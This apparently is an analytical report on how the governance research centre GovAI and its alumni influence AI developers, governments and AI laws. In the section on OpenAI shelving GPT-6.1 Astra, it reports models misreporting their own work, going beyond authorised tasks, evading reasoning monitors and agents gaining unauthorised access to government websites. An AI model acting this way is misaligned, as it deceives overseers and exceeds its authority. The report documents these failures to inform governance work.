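This is one case, told by Turner, who lost the argument and was a technical researcher with no official role in the decision. It still suggests a limit to Dafoe's approach. An adviser can have real influence over how a company does something it already plans to do, but will find it much harder to talk the company out of a deal with a powerful customer. Dafoe's academic work is consistent with this. He told 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an advantage from a technology, military and economic competition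 eventually forces the others to adopt it or lose out.

### The OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman

An obvious response to Turner's story is that he had no vote. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both later sat on GovAI's board, could vote to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive because they were directors of the non-profit that controlled the company. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

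By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

The board used its formal authority to fire Altman on Friday. It had the same legal powers on Tuesday, so formal authority cannot explain why he got his job back. By then, the directors risked being in charge of a company without employees. Staff pressure was decisive, and it worked against the directors who had tried to hold the chief executive to account.

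Commercial interest made the threat credible. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and could hire nearly everyone who left. Employees were also expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Money probably does not explain every signature, because the board had said very little about its reasons and many employees trusted Altman more than four directors they hardly knew.

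It is unclear whether safety was the issue. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, since a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety also has a safety problem.

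The directors did change a few things. OpenAI got a new board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024. But they did not achieve their main aim. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments must intervene. A defender of GovAI could instead conclude that the directors handled it badly, and that they might have succeeded if they had explained themselves and won over senior staff before acting. If so, it would be worth training directors to be better prepared, though they would still need employees' support, which no legal document can provide.

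### The teams that OpenAI dissolved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. The team's leaders apparently could not enforce the public promise when colleagues needed the same chips.

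In October 2024, OpenAI broke up a second team, AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Dafoe lists its head, Miles Brundage, among the people who have gone through GovAI. When Brundage resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he wanted to publish more freely than he could as an employee. He had spent six years at the company and held a senior advisory post, about as good a position as a governance researcher could hope for, but decided he could do more outside.

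Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work. OpenAI moved the remaining members of both teams to other groups, and it kept separate staff for testing dangerous capabilities. Some people argue that safety researchers achieve more when they work alongside the engineers who build the products. But a team with its own head has someone who can ask the leadership for resources and complain when they don't arrive. After a reorganisation, its members have to make those requests through managers with other priorities.

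One departure from this period did change company policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After *Vox* reported that OpenAI was threatening to take back the shares of people who refused, the company dropped the threat and released former employees from such agreements. Resigning worked because it came with publicity and because the policy was embarrassing and easy to abandon. The change affected AI safety indirectly, by letting former employees warn the public at less financial risk.

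### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its most capable model, in October 2026, but called the release off on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas.

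The employees who ran the tests clearly mattered in this case. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers flagged the behaviour first and OpenAI then abandoned the launch. Without the tests, the leadership might have learned of the problem from customer complaints. Jain explained the decision to the press, but she may have made it, recommended it or only presented it. Nobody with the power to overrule the decision did so, but nothing else about formal authority is certain.

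OpenAI also had business reasons to wait. Customers that let an AI agent work on their files need to know what it did, so a model that misreports its actions is a bad product as well as a safety problem. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, planned to keep the underlying model for further training.

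Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would also have been legally and politically risky at the time. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. In the same weeks, the company paused training its most capable models.

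Competition, however, gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead with the launch. Anthropic released a new model on the day of the cancellation, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI therefore gave something up by cancelling, and it deserves some credit for that. The most likely explanation is that the staff gave a clear warning when the leadership had strong reasons of its own to listen. Nobody knows whether the same warning would have stopped the launch a year earlier, before the scandals.

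The insiders gained a delay of less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The new model did not fix the faults of the old one. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by thezvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

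That comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI shelved. But one of the two reasons Jain gave for holding GPT-6.1 back was how the model reports on its work, and on one measure of this, OpenAI released a model that was worse than GPT-6. OpenAI stopped the September release under its own standard, and in November it was also OpenAI that decided GPT-6.2 met that standard.

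### Do safety-minded employees do harm?

Some people who worry about AI think that nobody who shares their worry should work for a developer, partly because they fear that such employees lend it respectability. A company can point to a well-known governance expert on its staff when a regulator asks whether it takes the risks seriously, or when a graduate hesitates to accept a job there. Dafoe comes close to endorsing this effect, because he wants to strengthen DeepMind's leaders so that a responsible developer has more influence than a careless one. This makes sense only if he has judged DeepMind correctly and it stays responsible.

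Safety work can also speed up the company's AI development. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a mass market. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra could have a similar effect. If OpenAI learns to build agents that stay within their instructions, businesses will trust them with more work and OpenAI will earn more money to train the next model.

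A third worry is that employees gradually adopt the company's views. They are paid partly in shares, have friends among their colleagues, and hear the arguments for the next launch every day. Resignations make this worse across the company, even if no individual changes her mind. Leike, Brundage and Turner all left, and the people who remain are on average more comfortable with what the company is doing. No one seems to have measured how large this effect is.

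In a comment under *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellowship alumni in his dataset, around 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Like his 80% figure, this is a quick estimate for all nine fellowships, and he didn't break it down by role. Some of the 30 may work on public policy, which GovAI would count as a success, while others may be making the models more capable. If GovAI's 118 alumni followed the average, about five would be in this group. Developers employ thousands of people, so five more are unlikely to speed up AI much unless one of them is exceptional.

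Experts outside a company can still influence it. Kokotajlo changed OpenAI's exit agreements by leaving, and outsiders can work through the press, the courts and governments. The usual argument that an absent expert has no influence is much more convincing for decisions that outsiders never hear of. If a tester finds deception in an unreleased model, only people inside the company can argue about what to do next. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on sale before an outside critic could have run the first test.

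Both sides tend to forget replaceability. If a governance expert turns down a job at a developer, the company will usually hire someone else, who may supply the same framework and respectability. The expert's choice matters to the extent that she differs from the runner-up, for instance because she understands the tests better or is more willing to tell a vice-president that he is wrong. For a junior researcher that difference may be small, so her choice may do little good or harm. For someone like Dafoe it is large, because few people have his knowledge or access, or would reassure a regulator as much.

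On balance, the case for taking such jobs is stronger when the work is testing models and reporting the results than when it is mainly representing the company to outsiders. A good tester finds out things the leadership would otherwise not know, and she adds little to the company's respectability because few people have heard of her. The worst case is a prominent adviser who stays despite losing every important argument, because she makes the company look more respectable without changing its important decisions.

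### When GovAI advises its alumni's employers

GovAI lists jobs its alumni get at AI developers among its successes, but it also evaluates what developers do. In 2024 its researchers designed a rubric for grading safety frameworks while its founder's team at Google DeepMind was working on such a framework. For 2025, GovAI planned to contribute to the "development, refinement, and evaluation" of developers' policies. An organisation that evaluates a policy it helped to write is partly assessing its own work, and giving a low grade is also personally awkward if a former colleague wrote the rest.

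GovAI avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing company money, but others remain. Its current fellows may hope to work at a developer and hesitate to publish criticism of a likely employer. Its researchers need developers' cooperation because much of what they study is confidential. And a centre that measures success partly by where its alumni work will find it hard to conclude that some of those employers are so reckless that nobody should work for them. These conflicts can influence even honest people, though there is no public evidence that GovAI has softened a finding to please a company.

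The same ties also improve GovAI's advice. A former colleague at DeepMind can explain why a proposed test would take too long, or which part of a framework the engineers ignore. Cutting those ties would make GovAI more independent but less well informed, and it would lose more than it gained because its main strength is expertise. It would do better to disclose the ties. It could publish how many of its alumni work at each developer and which developers' policies it has helped to draft. It could also leave the grading of those policies to people who had no part in writing them.

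## What outside experts can change inside governments

Governments can make a test compulsory, demand information or ban a sale, which a safety team inside a developer cannot do. But they employ few people who understand the most capable AI models, and GovAI bases much of its case on that shortage. A governance researcher who joins a ministry may be the only person at a meeting who can tell whether a developer's test results are meaningful, whereas at Google DeepMind she would have many expert colleagues.

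### The argument from scarcity

Suppose a minister wants advice by Friday on whether companies should have to test their models before release. Officials without technical knowledge will rely on whoever can explain the options. That person drafts the paper and chooses which options, costs and objections the minister sees. Other departments will amend the draft, but it will be their starting point. One expert in the right post could therefore shape a whole policy, but would matter much less if twenty colleagues could have written the same paper.

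Budgets suggest that governments have few such experts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing advanced models, has roughly $10 million a year, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Annual Report 2025*. GovAI spent more than that in 2025. The institute compares the center's budget with the €190 million that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher, but this comparison is less informative, because such packages usually pay out over several years and go to a handful of star engineers.

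The American centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people if each costs $250,000 a year including overheads, and for fewer if the centre also has to buy computing time. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Other things being equal, one more expert should make a bigger difference in the American centre.

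But a small budget doesn't prove that good candidates are hard to find. The Institute for Law and AI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before, and GovAI also gets thousands for its own. Governments may mainly lack money for posts, and they pay far less than developers. Training another candidate solves neither problem, but a research centre can get around both by lending a government one of its staff, as can a donor by paying a fellow's salary.

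Being one of a government's few experts also doesn't necessarily bring power over its decisions. An expert in an office of 40 people may have a large say in what the office concludes, but a government that spends so little on the office may not listen to it. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber capabilities. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A specialist at the testing centre could have written an excellent assessment without ever meeting him.

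### How secondments and permanent moves work

In a secondment, a researcher works for a government department or international body for a limited time and then returns to her employer. GovAI offers secondments mainly to its Research Scholars, who go part-time or full-time. The host gets an expert without creating a permanent post, and the researcher learns how officials make decisions. But she may leave before ministers decide anything, and a successor who disagrees with her can drop her proposals.

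Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was previously seconded to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy between departments, and the science department leads on AI regulation, so he probably advised on other people's proposals more than he wrote his own. GovAI does not say what he worked on there or name any decision he influenced, so nobody can check whether other officials already wanted what he recommended, and it would be wrong to credit him with a change in British policy. His experience inside government may have been useful later, when he helped draft the EU's code of practice.

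In 2024 GovAI also had staff on secondment at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the department. The department was then preparing a bill on the most capable AI models, and in October GovAI and another think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, held a workshop on the proposals. Labour had already promised such legislation before it won the election that July, so GovAI did not put the idea on the agenda. GovAI could still have improved the text, but the government put off introducing the bill to Parliament, despite GovAI's good access to the officials responsible for it.

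GovAI also lent two people to the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which helps member countries think about long-term developments. The OECD cannot order its members to regulate AI. In the same period, a GovAI researcher, Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund), led a survey of experts with the OECD on thresholds for advanced AI, meaning the levels of risk or capability at which a developer should have to act. The experts generally agreed that several groups should set these thresholds together. Their agreement suggests that many already held this view, and GovAI names no government that changed its policy because of the survey or the work of the two people it lent.

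Permanent moves can have larger effects. Jade Leung was GovAI's head of research and partnerships while it was part of Oxford, and then worked on governance at OpenAI. In autumn 2023 she joined the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team that soon became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. She became its chief technology officer, and by November 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

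Leung did not cause the British government to set up the institute. Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to the taskforce in spring 2023, months before she arrived. The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was already recruiting researchers when she joined. Sunak's advisers Matt Clifford and Henry de Zoete were also pushing for the government to take the most capable models seriously.

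As chief technology officer, Leung helped run the institute's technical work. The institute has tested models from leading developers before their release and published software that others can use to run such tests. She probably influenced which dangers it tested for, whom it hired and how it explained the results to ministers, but she shares the credit for these choices with its director and chief scientist. Her work as the Prime Minister's adviser is harder to judge because such advice is confidential.

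Few people in 2023 had worked both at an AI developer and in AI governance and were willing to take a civil service salary. Without Leung, the institute would have found another senior technologist, but perhaps a less suitable one or several months later. She therefore probably made more difference than any of the secondees. GovAI deserves only part of the credit, since she went to OpenAI in between and might have entered government without GovAI. She was also on GovAI's staff, so her career is weak evidence of whether a three-month fellowship works.

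### Elections, reshuffles and lost access

Britain and the United States both changed government after elections in 2024, but outside experts lost much less access in Britain. A British minister brings in a few special advisers, while the civil servants stay. A new American president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, so an expert who advised one of the outgoing appointees can lose her best contact on inauguration day.

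When Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, de Zoete's job as Sunak's adviser ended. The institute survived, although the new government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in early 2025. Leung stayed and later advised a Labour prime minister. Contacts with ministers did not last as long. Three people held the post of science secretary between June 2024 and September 2025, and an outside centre has to win over each new minister. GovAI seems to have done this quickly with Kanishka Narayan, who became minister for AI and online safety in September 2025 and spoke at GovAI's London office on 10 November.

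GovAI started from a weaker position in the United States. In 2024 it spent comparatively little time on American policymakers and worked mainly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Career staff may still have valued GovAI's work, but their new superiors had different priorities.

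The centre then had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, took the job in April 2026. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials objected that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's milder account, that it chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

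Burns's case counts strongly against the argument from scarcity. The government had an unfilled post and a qualified expert willing to take it, but it turned him away because it did not trust his former employer, a problem that more training could not have solved.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he had scientific experience and the right political connections. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) reports that he resigned after about three months. The head of the parent institute took over as acting director.

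Access to the White House was not much more stable. Lynne Parker, a senior official in the White House science office, joined in January 2025 and left that summer. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reports that Dean Ball, a senior adviser there, was also leaving. Sriram Krishnan, who helped craft the administration's policy on advanced AI, announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). All this happened under one president, and a think tank that had spent a year building a relationship with any of these officials would have had to start again.

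By autumn 2026 the administration had renamed the testing centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. The move might give the centre's experts more influence, because they would work closer to the people who decide, but it might also make it harder for them to report results the White House dislikes. The centre had already stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain AI systems, and ABC News reports that in August Congress began asking why. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the experts are influencing decisions or the White House is ignoring them.

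GovAI responded to the change of government by expanding its American work and choosing subjects that interested the new administration. In 2025 it ran its first fellowship in Washington and advised on promoting exports, building data centres and how the Labor Department could carry out its part of Trump's AI plan. These are legitimate subjects, and a centre that ignores what officials want to know will have little influence. But helping the government measure AI's effect on jobs does little to prevent the catastrophes that Dafoe had in mind when he wrote GovAI's theory of impact. A centre that has to change what it works on to keep its access can therefore lose some of its impact.

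Turnover matters because policies take years. Suppose an expert has a one-in-three chance of losing her access each year, and her proposal needs four years to go from first draft to enforcement. The chance that she keeps her access for all four years is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Nobody has measured how often experts actually lose access, but the rate is probably lower for a British civil servant than for an adviser to an American appointee. A proposal can survive the loss of her access if it becomes law or other officials adopt it, but it usually won't if it depends on her being there to defend it.

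### Politico and the fellows in Congress

A centre that influences governments also has to account for who funds it. In October 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest known funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows were already taking part in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

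The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people part-time for ten weeks and pays them between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, according to a recruitment notice on a Rutgers University jobs page. The host office gets an expert without paying from its own budget. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy supplied Horizon's first $2.9 million. American law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government under such arrangements, so the critics complained of undue influence and conflicts of interest.

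They feared that fellows who shared their funder's worry about human extinction would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. They also suspected that the fellows' work would help large AI companies. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. At the time, two senators were drafting a plan to make companies get a licence before working on advanced AI. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argues that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a retelling of the Politico story in the right-wing magazine The New American.

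Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had at first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon presents itself as non-partisan and takes no positions on legislation.

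Levine's answer deals with direct control but leaves out indirect influence. A funder that never sees a list of candidates has still decided that Congress should get specialists in AI rather than, say, housing. It can also decline to renew the grant if it dislikes the results, and Horizon's staff know this without being told.

In a Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) went further than Bordelon and called the influence covert. That seems unfair, since Horizon publishes the names of its fellows and where they work. The suspicion that the fellows serve the AI companies is also too simple, because many people in Open Philanthropy's circle favour strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which reduce American chip makers' sales. Their position on licensing might help established developers, but they may hold it for other reasons.

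The best argument for Horizon is that Congress would otherwise get its technical advice from worse sources. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes how lawmakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and Horizon's founders wanted to avoid a repeat with AI. A senator's assistant who cannot assess a claim about an AI model will probably ask a lobbyist, and the large technology companies employ many. A fellow who answers to the senator's office has fewer reasons to mislead it than a lobbyist does.

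Outside groups have also long paid for congressional fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has helped place scientists in Congress since 1973. Dozens of scientific societies with different fields and interests sponsor those fellows, so no single donor can decide what kind of expert Congress gets. Horizon, by contrast, began with one dominant donor and a few closely related subjects.

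Defenders of such programmes also tend to tell donors that a well-placed fellow can improve important decisions, while telling critics that fellows merely assist elected politicians. Both claims can be true if fellows improve the quality of a policy without changing its direction, but a programme with little influence cannot have a large impact. Anyone who credits Horizon or GovAI with changing policy has to accept that the public may reasonably ask who funded that work.

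### What concentrated funding does to advice

Research on other donors shows that money can affect what supposedly independent organisations tell governments. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied American companies whose charitable foundations gave money to non-profits. After a donation, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same proposed regulations as the company, and its comments became more similar to the company's. Officials who read both could mistake them for two independent opinions.

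The study was about corporate money, which GovAI refuses. Open Philanthropy does not sell a product that regulation could make more profitable. But a foundation can have strong opinions about policy, and an organisation that wants another grant has reasons to keep those opinions in mind. The finding therefore gives some reason to expect donor influence at GovAI, though it is probably weaker.

In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz describes think tanks as organisations that depend on donors, politicians, journalists and academics at once and have to balance their demands. In his account, a think tank gets some freedom from each group because it can fall back on the others. GovAI can seek recognition from universities, developers and several governments, but very few of them could replace its largest donor's money.

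Donors can influence research conclusions without dictating them, by funding researchers who already agree with them. For example, a foundation worried about engineered pandemics will find sincere experts who share the worry, while an equally able sceptic works on something else. If the foundation is wrong, the field as a whole will focus too much on pandemics, even if every paper is honest.

Officials are especially exposed to this when they consult several organisations with the same funder. Suppose that each of three think tanks has a 20% chance of giving bad advice. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they share the same assumptions and always err together, the chance is 20%. An official who hears the same answer three times will feel much more confident in either case, but she has good reason to only if the errors are independent.

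There is some evidence that GovAI's funding has not narrowed its work to its funders' best-known concerns. Its researchers have published on the limits of regulating advanced AI, on productivity in legal work and on sharing AI's economic benefits between countries. No funder is publicly known to have changed one of GovAI's findings, but such cases would rarely become public. GovAI and its funders could also share assumptions about the most important topics, even though its research covers a broad range.

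Legitimacy also matters, because even correct advice can lose its effect if people distrust its source. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic worsened its dispute with the Trump administration by enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". His technical knowledge did not help, because officials already saw him as an opponent. Having one dominant donor likewise gives a research centre's opponents an easy reason to dismiss it after any election.

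New donors would therefore improve GovAI's reputation almost immediately, but they would make its advice more independent only if they disagreed with existing donors about something important. A second foundation with the same advisers and the same view of AI risk would mostly protect the budget. GovAI could do more for its independence by paying informed critics to review its main recommendations before it sends them to a government, and publishing their reviews. It could also name the funder of each secondment, since both the public and the officials who rely on a seconded expert should know who pays that expert.

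## How research has entered AI laws, codes and company policies

GovAI's influence is easier to trace in laws, codes and company policies than in the decisions of a minister it advised in private, because these texts are dated and anyone can compare their wording with earlier advice. GovAI's claim to have changed a text is wrong if it gave the advice after the decision. If the advice came first, the claim is credible when the text follows it closely and few other people were saying the same thing.

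### Citation, access and influence

Suppose a ministry plans to make AI companies report serious accidents within 72 hours. A researcher meets the officials, argues for a 24-hour deadline and gives them her paper. The ministry cites the paper and thanks her in the acknowledgements but keeps the 72-hour deadline, so she had excellent access but no influence. In another country, an official reads the same paper and changes the deadline to 24 hours without ever mentioning the paper to anyone, so she changed the law there without having any access to officials.

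A citation shows that someone involved in a document knew of the research. It doesn't show when they read it, and officials sometimes choose a policy first and look for supporting papers afterwards. A meeting or secondment gives a researcher a chance to persuade people. A researcher thanked in the acknowledgements has usually commented on a draft, but the drafters may have ignored every comment. Evidence of influence has to show that the decision would otherwise have been different. An earlier draft can show this, as can an email asking for the change or an official who admits she changed her mind.

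GovAI's annual reports mostly offer evidence that it has access to the people who make AI policy. For 2024, GovAI says that several important projects drew on its researchers' work, including an international report on AI risks, the EU's code of practice and developers' safety frameworks. For 2025, it reports a growing number of requests for expert input from companies and governments. Neither report includes an example of a passage that changed because of GovAI, so outsiders have to look for that evidence themselves. GovAI may have good reasons for leaving this out, since much of the advice is confidential and officials dislike advisers who take credit in public.

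### Compute thresholds in the United States

A compute threshold makes a legal duty depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Regulators can't easily tell in advance whether a model will be dangerous, but the developer knows roughly how much computation the training will take because it has to pay for the chips. More computation tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm, so the threshold works as a rough first filter.

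On 6 July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek, Jade Leung and about twenty others published *Frontier AI regulation*, which called for safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator to enforce them. In an appendix, they mentioned 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold but said they had no definite recommendation. They estimated that a training run of this size would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone.

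A day later, in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) advised the White House science office that developers should have to report training runs above some threshold, but they did not give a number for it.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The order came almost four months after GovAI's advice and used the same 10²⁶ figure as the appendix to that advice, so GovAI could have influenced it.

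The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wanted a round figure just above the number of operations used to train any existing model would have chosen 10²⁶. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, probably the largest model of the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The table compares the order with ten of the more concrete recommendations GovAI's researchers made to the White House.

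| Recommendation of 7 July 2023 | In the order of 30 October 2023? |
|---|---|
| Developers report training runs above a threshold | Yes |
| Cloud companies check the identity of very large customers | In part, for foreign customers |
| Developers assess models for dangerous capabilities | In part: they report test results |
| Developers comply with cybersecurity standards | In part: they report their protections |
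| Government supports standards for the most capable models | In part, through guidance that companies may ignore |
| Outside experts scrutinise the models | No |
| Developers follow shared rules on when to release a model | No |
| Developers repeat the risk assessment when new information appears | No |
| The agency that enforces export controls gets a larger budget | No, and only Congress could grant it |
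| A registry tracks advanced chips, with random checks | No |

The order adopted one recommendation fully and four in part. Most of what it adopted concerned giving the government information, and most of the recommendations it left out would have restricted developers. An executive order can't create many new duties without Congress, so GovAI's researchers may have asked for things the White House could not deliver. They also wrote that developers might need a licence in the future, but hedged this so heavily that it is hard to say whether the government rejected it.

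### Who else wanted the American threshold

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) was a joint effort between GovAI and other organisations. OpenAI lists it among its publications, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has it on its website. One co-author said at the time that its main value was bringing together people from many organisations to make the case for regulation, even if having so many co-authors meant weaker recommendations. That may well have been the right strategy, but when a paper persuades officials by showing how many people agree, little of the credit can go to any one of the organisations behind it.

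OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar in May 2023, when they called for an international authority to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. So people with access to the White House were already discussing the idea before GovAI's researchers sent their advice.

RAND, a large American think tank, has a better claim than GovAI to have influenced the executive order, which more closely resembles RAND's proposal. In April 2023 RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a Senate subcommittee that the Defense Department should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. The order relied on the same law and required companies to report both. GovAI's July advice mentioned neither the law nor a duty to report clusters.

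Evidence also suggests that RAND helped draft the order. In a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cites Matheny's own statement that RAND had helped the White House write it. Cruz also cites a Politico report that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

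Cruz is a hostile source, who accuses the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor Americans and treats RAND as complicit. But his best evidence is Matheny's admission, which doesn't depend on Cruz's opinions.

He also argues, less convincingly, that the order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, made to Congress on 19 September 2023. That was only 41 days before Biden signed it. RAND may already have been helping with the draft by then, in which case Alstott could have been recommending things he knew the White House was planning, and that would explain why all six were in the order.

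Some White House staff also did not need an outside paper to think of computing power. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. Buchanan, who later became the White House's special adviser on AI, had written a CSET paper in 2020 that described computing power as one of the three inputs to AI and discussed how governments could use it. The newspaper acknowledges that such ties do not prove that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's views, and Buchanan says he answered only to the President and senior staff.

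GovAI, RAND and CSET all received money from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift to RAND, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The gift was made in October 2023, the same month as the executive order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND earlier that year, and Cruz puts the total for 2023 at $16 million.

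Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and GovAI, so its impact on the threshold may be greater than that of either group. Suppose either group could, on its own, have persuaded the White House to adopt the threshold. If one had not existed, the other would still have secured it, so neither group had any counterfactual impact, but their funder did. An evaluator judging Open Philanthropy's spending could therefore credit it with the threshold and still conclude that closing GovAI in 2022 would not have changed that outcome.

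The record suggests that GovAI contributed a little to the American threshold. Its researchers helped make the idea respectable and sent it to the right office in time. The evidence that RAND helped write the order's text is much stronger. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Compute thresholds in the EU

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold, and neither did the European Parliament's version of June 2023. Negotiators added one during the final talks, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The agreed text presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

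GovAI's main paper on training compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024). It argues that governments should use thresholds only to pick out models for closer inspection, because computation is a very crude proxy for risk. Computation correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with its risks, and none of these correlations is perfect. The paper cites the American order and the EU's Act as examples of laws that already take this approach.

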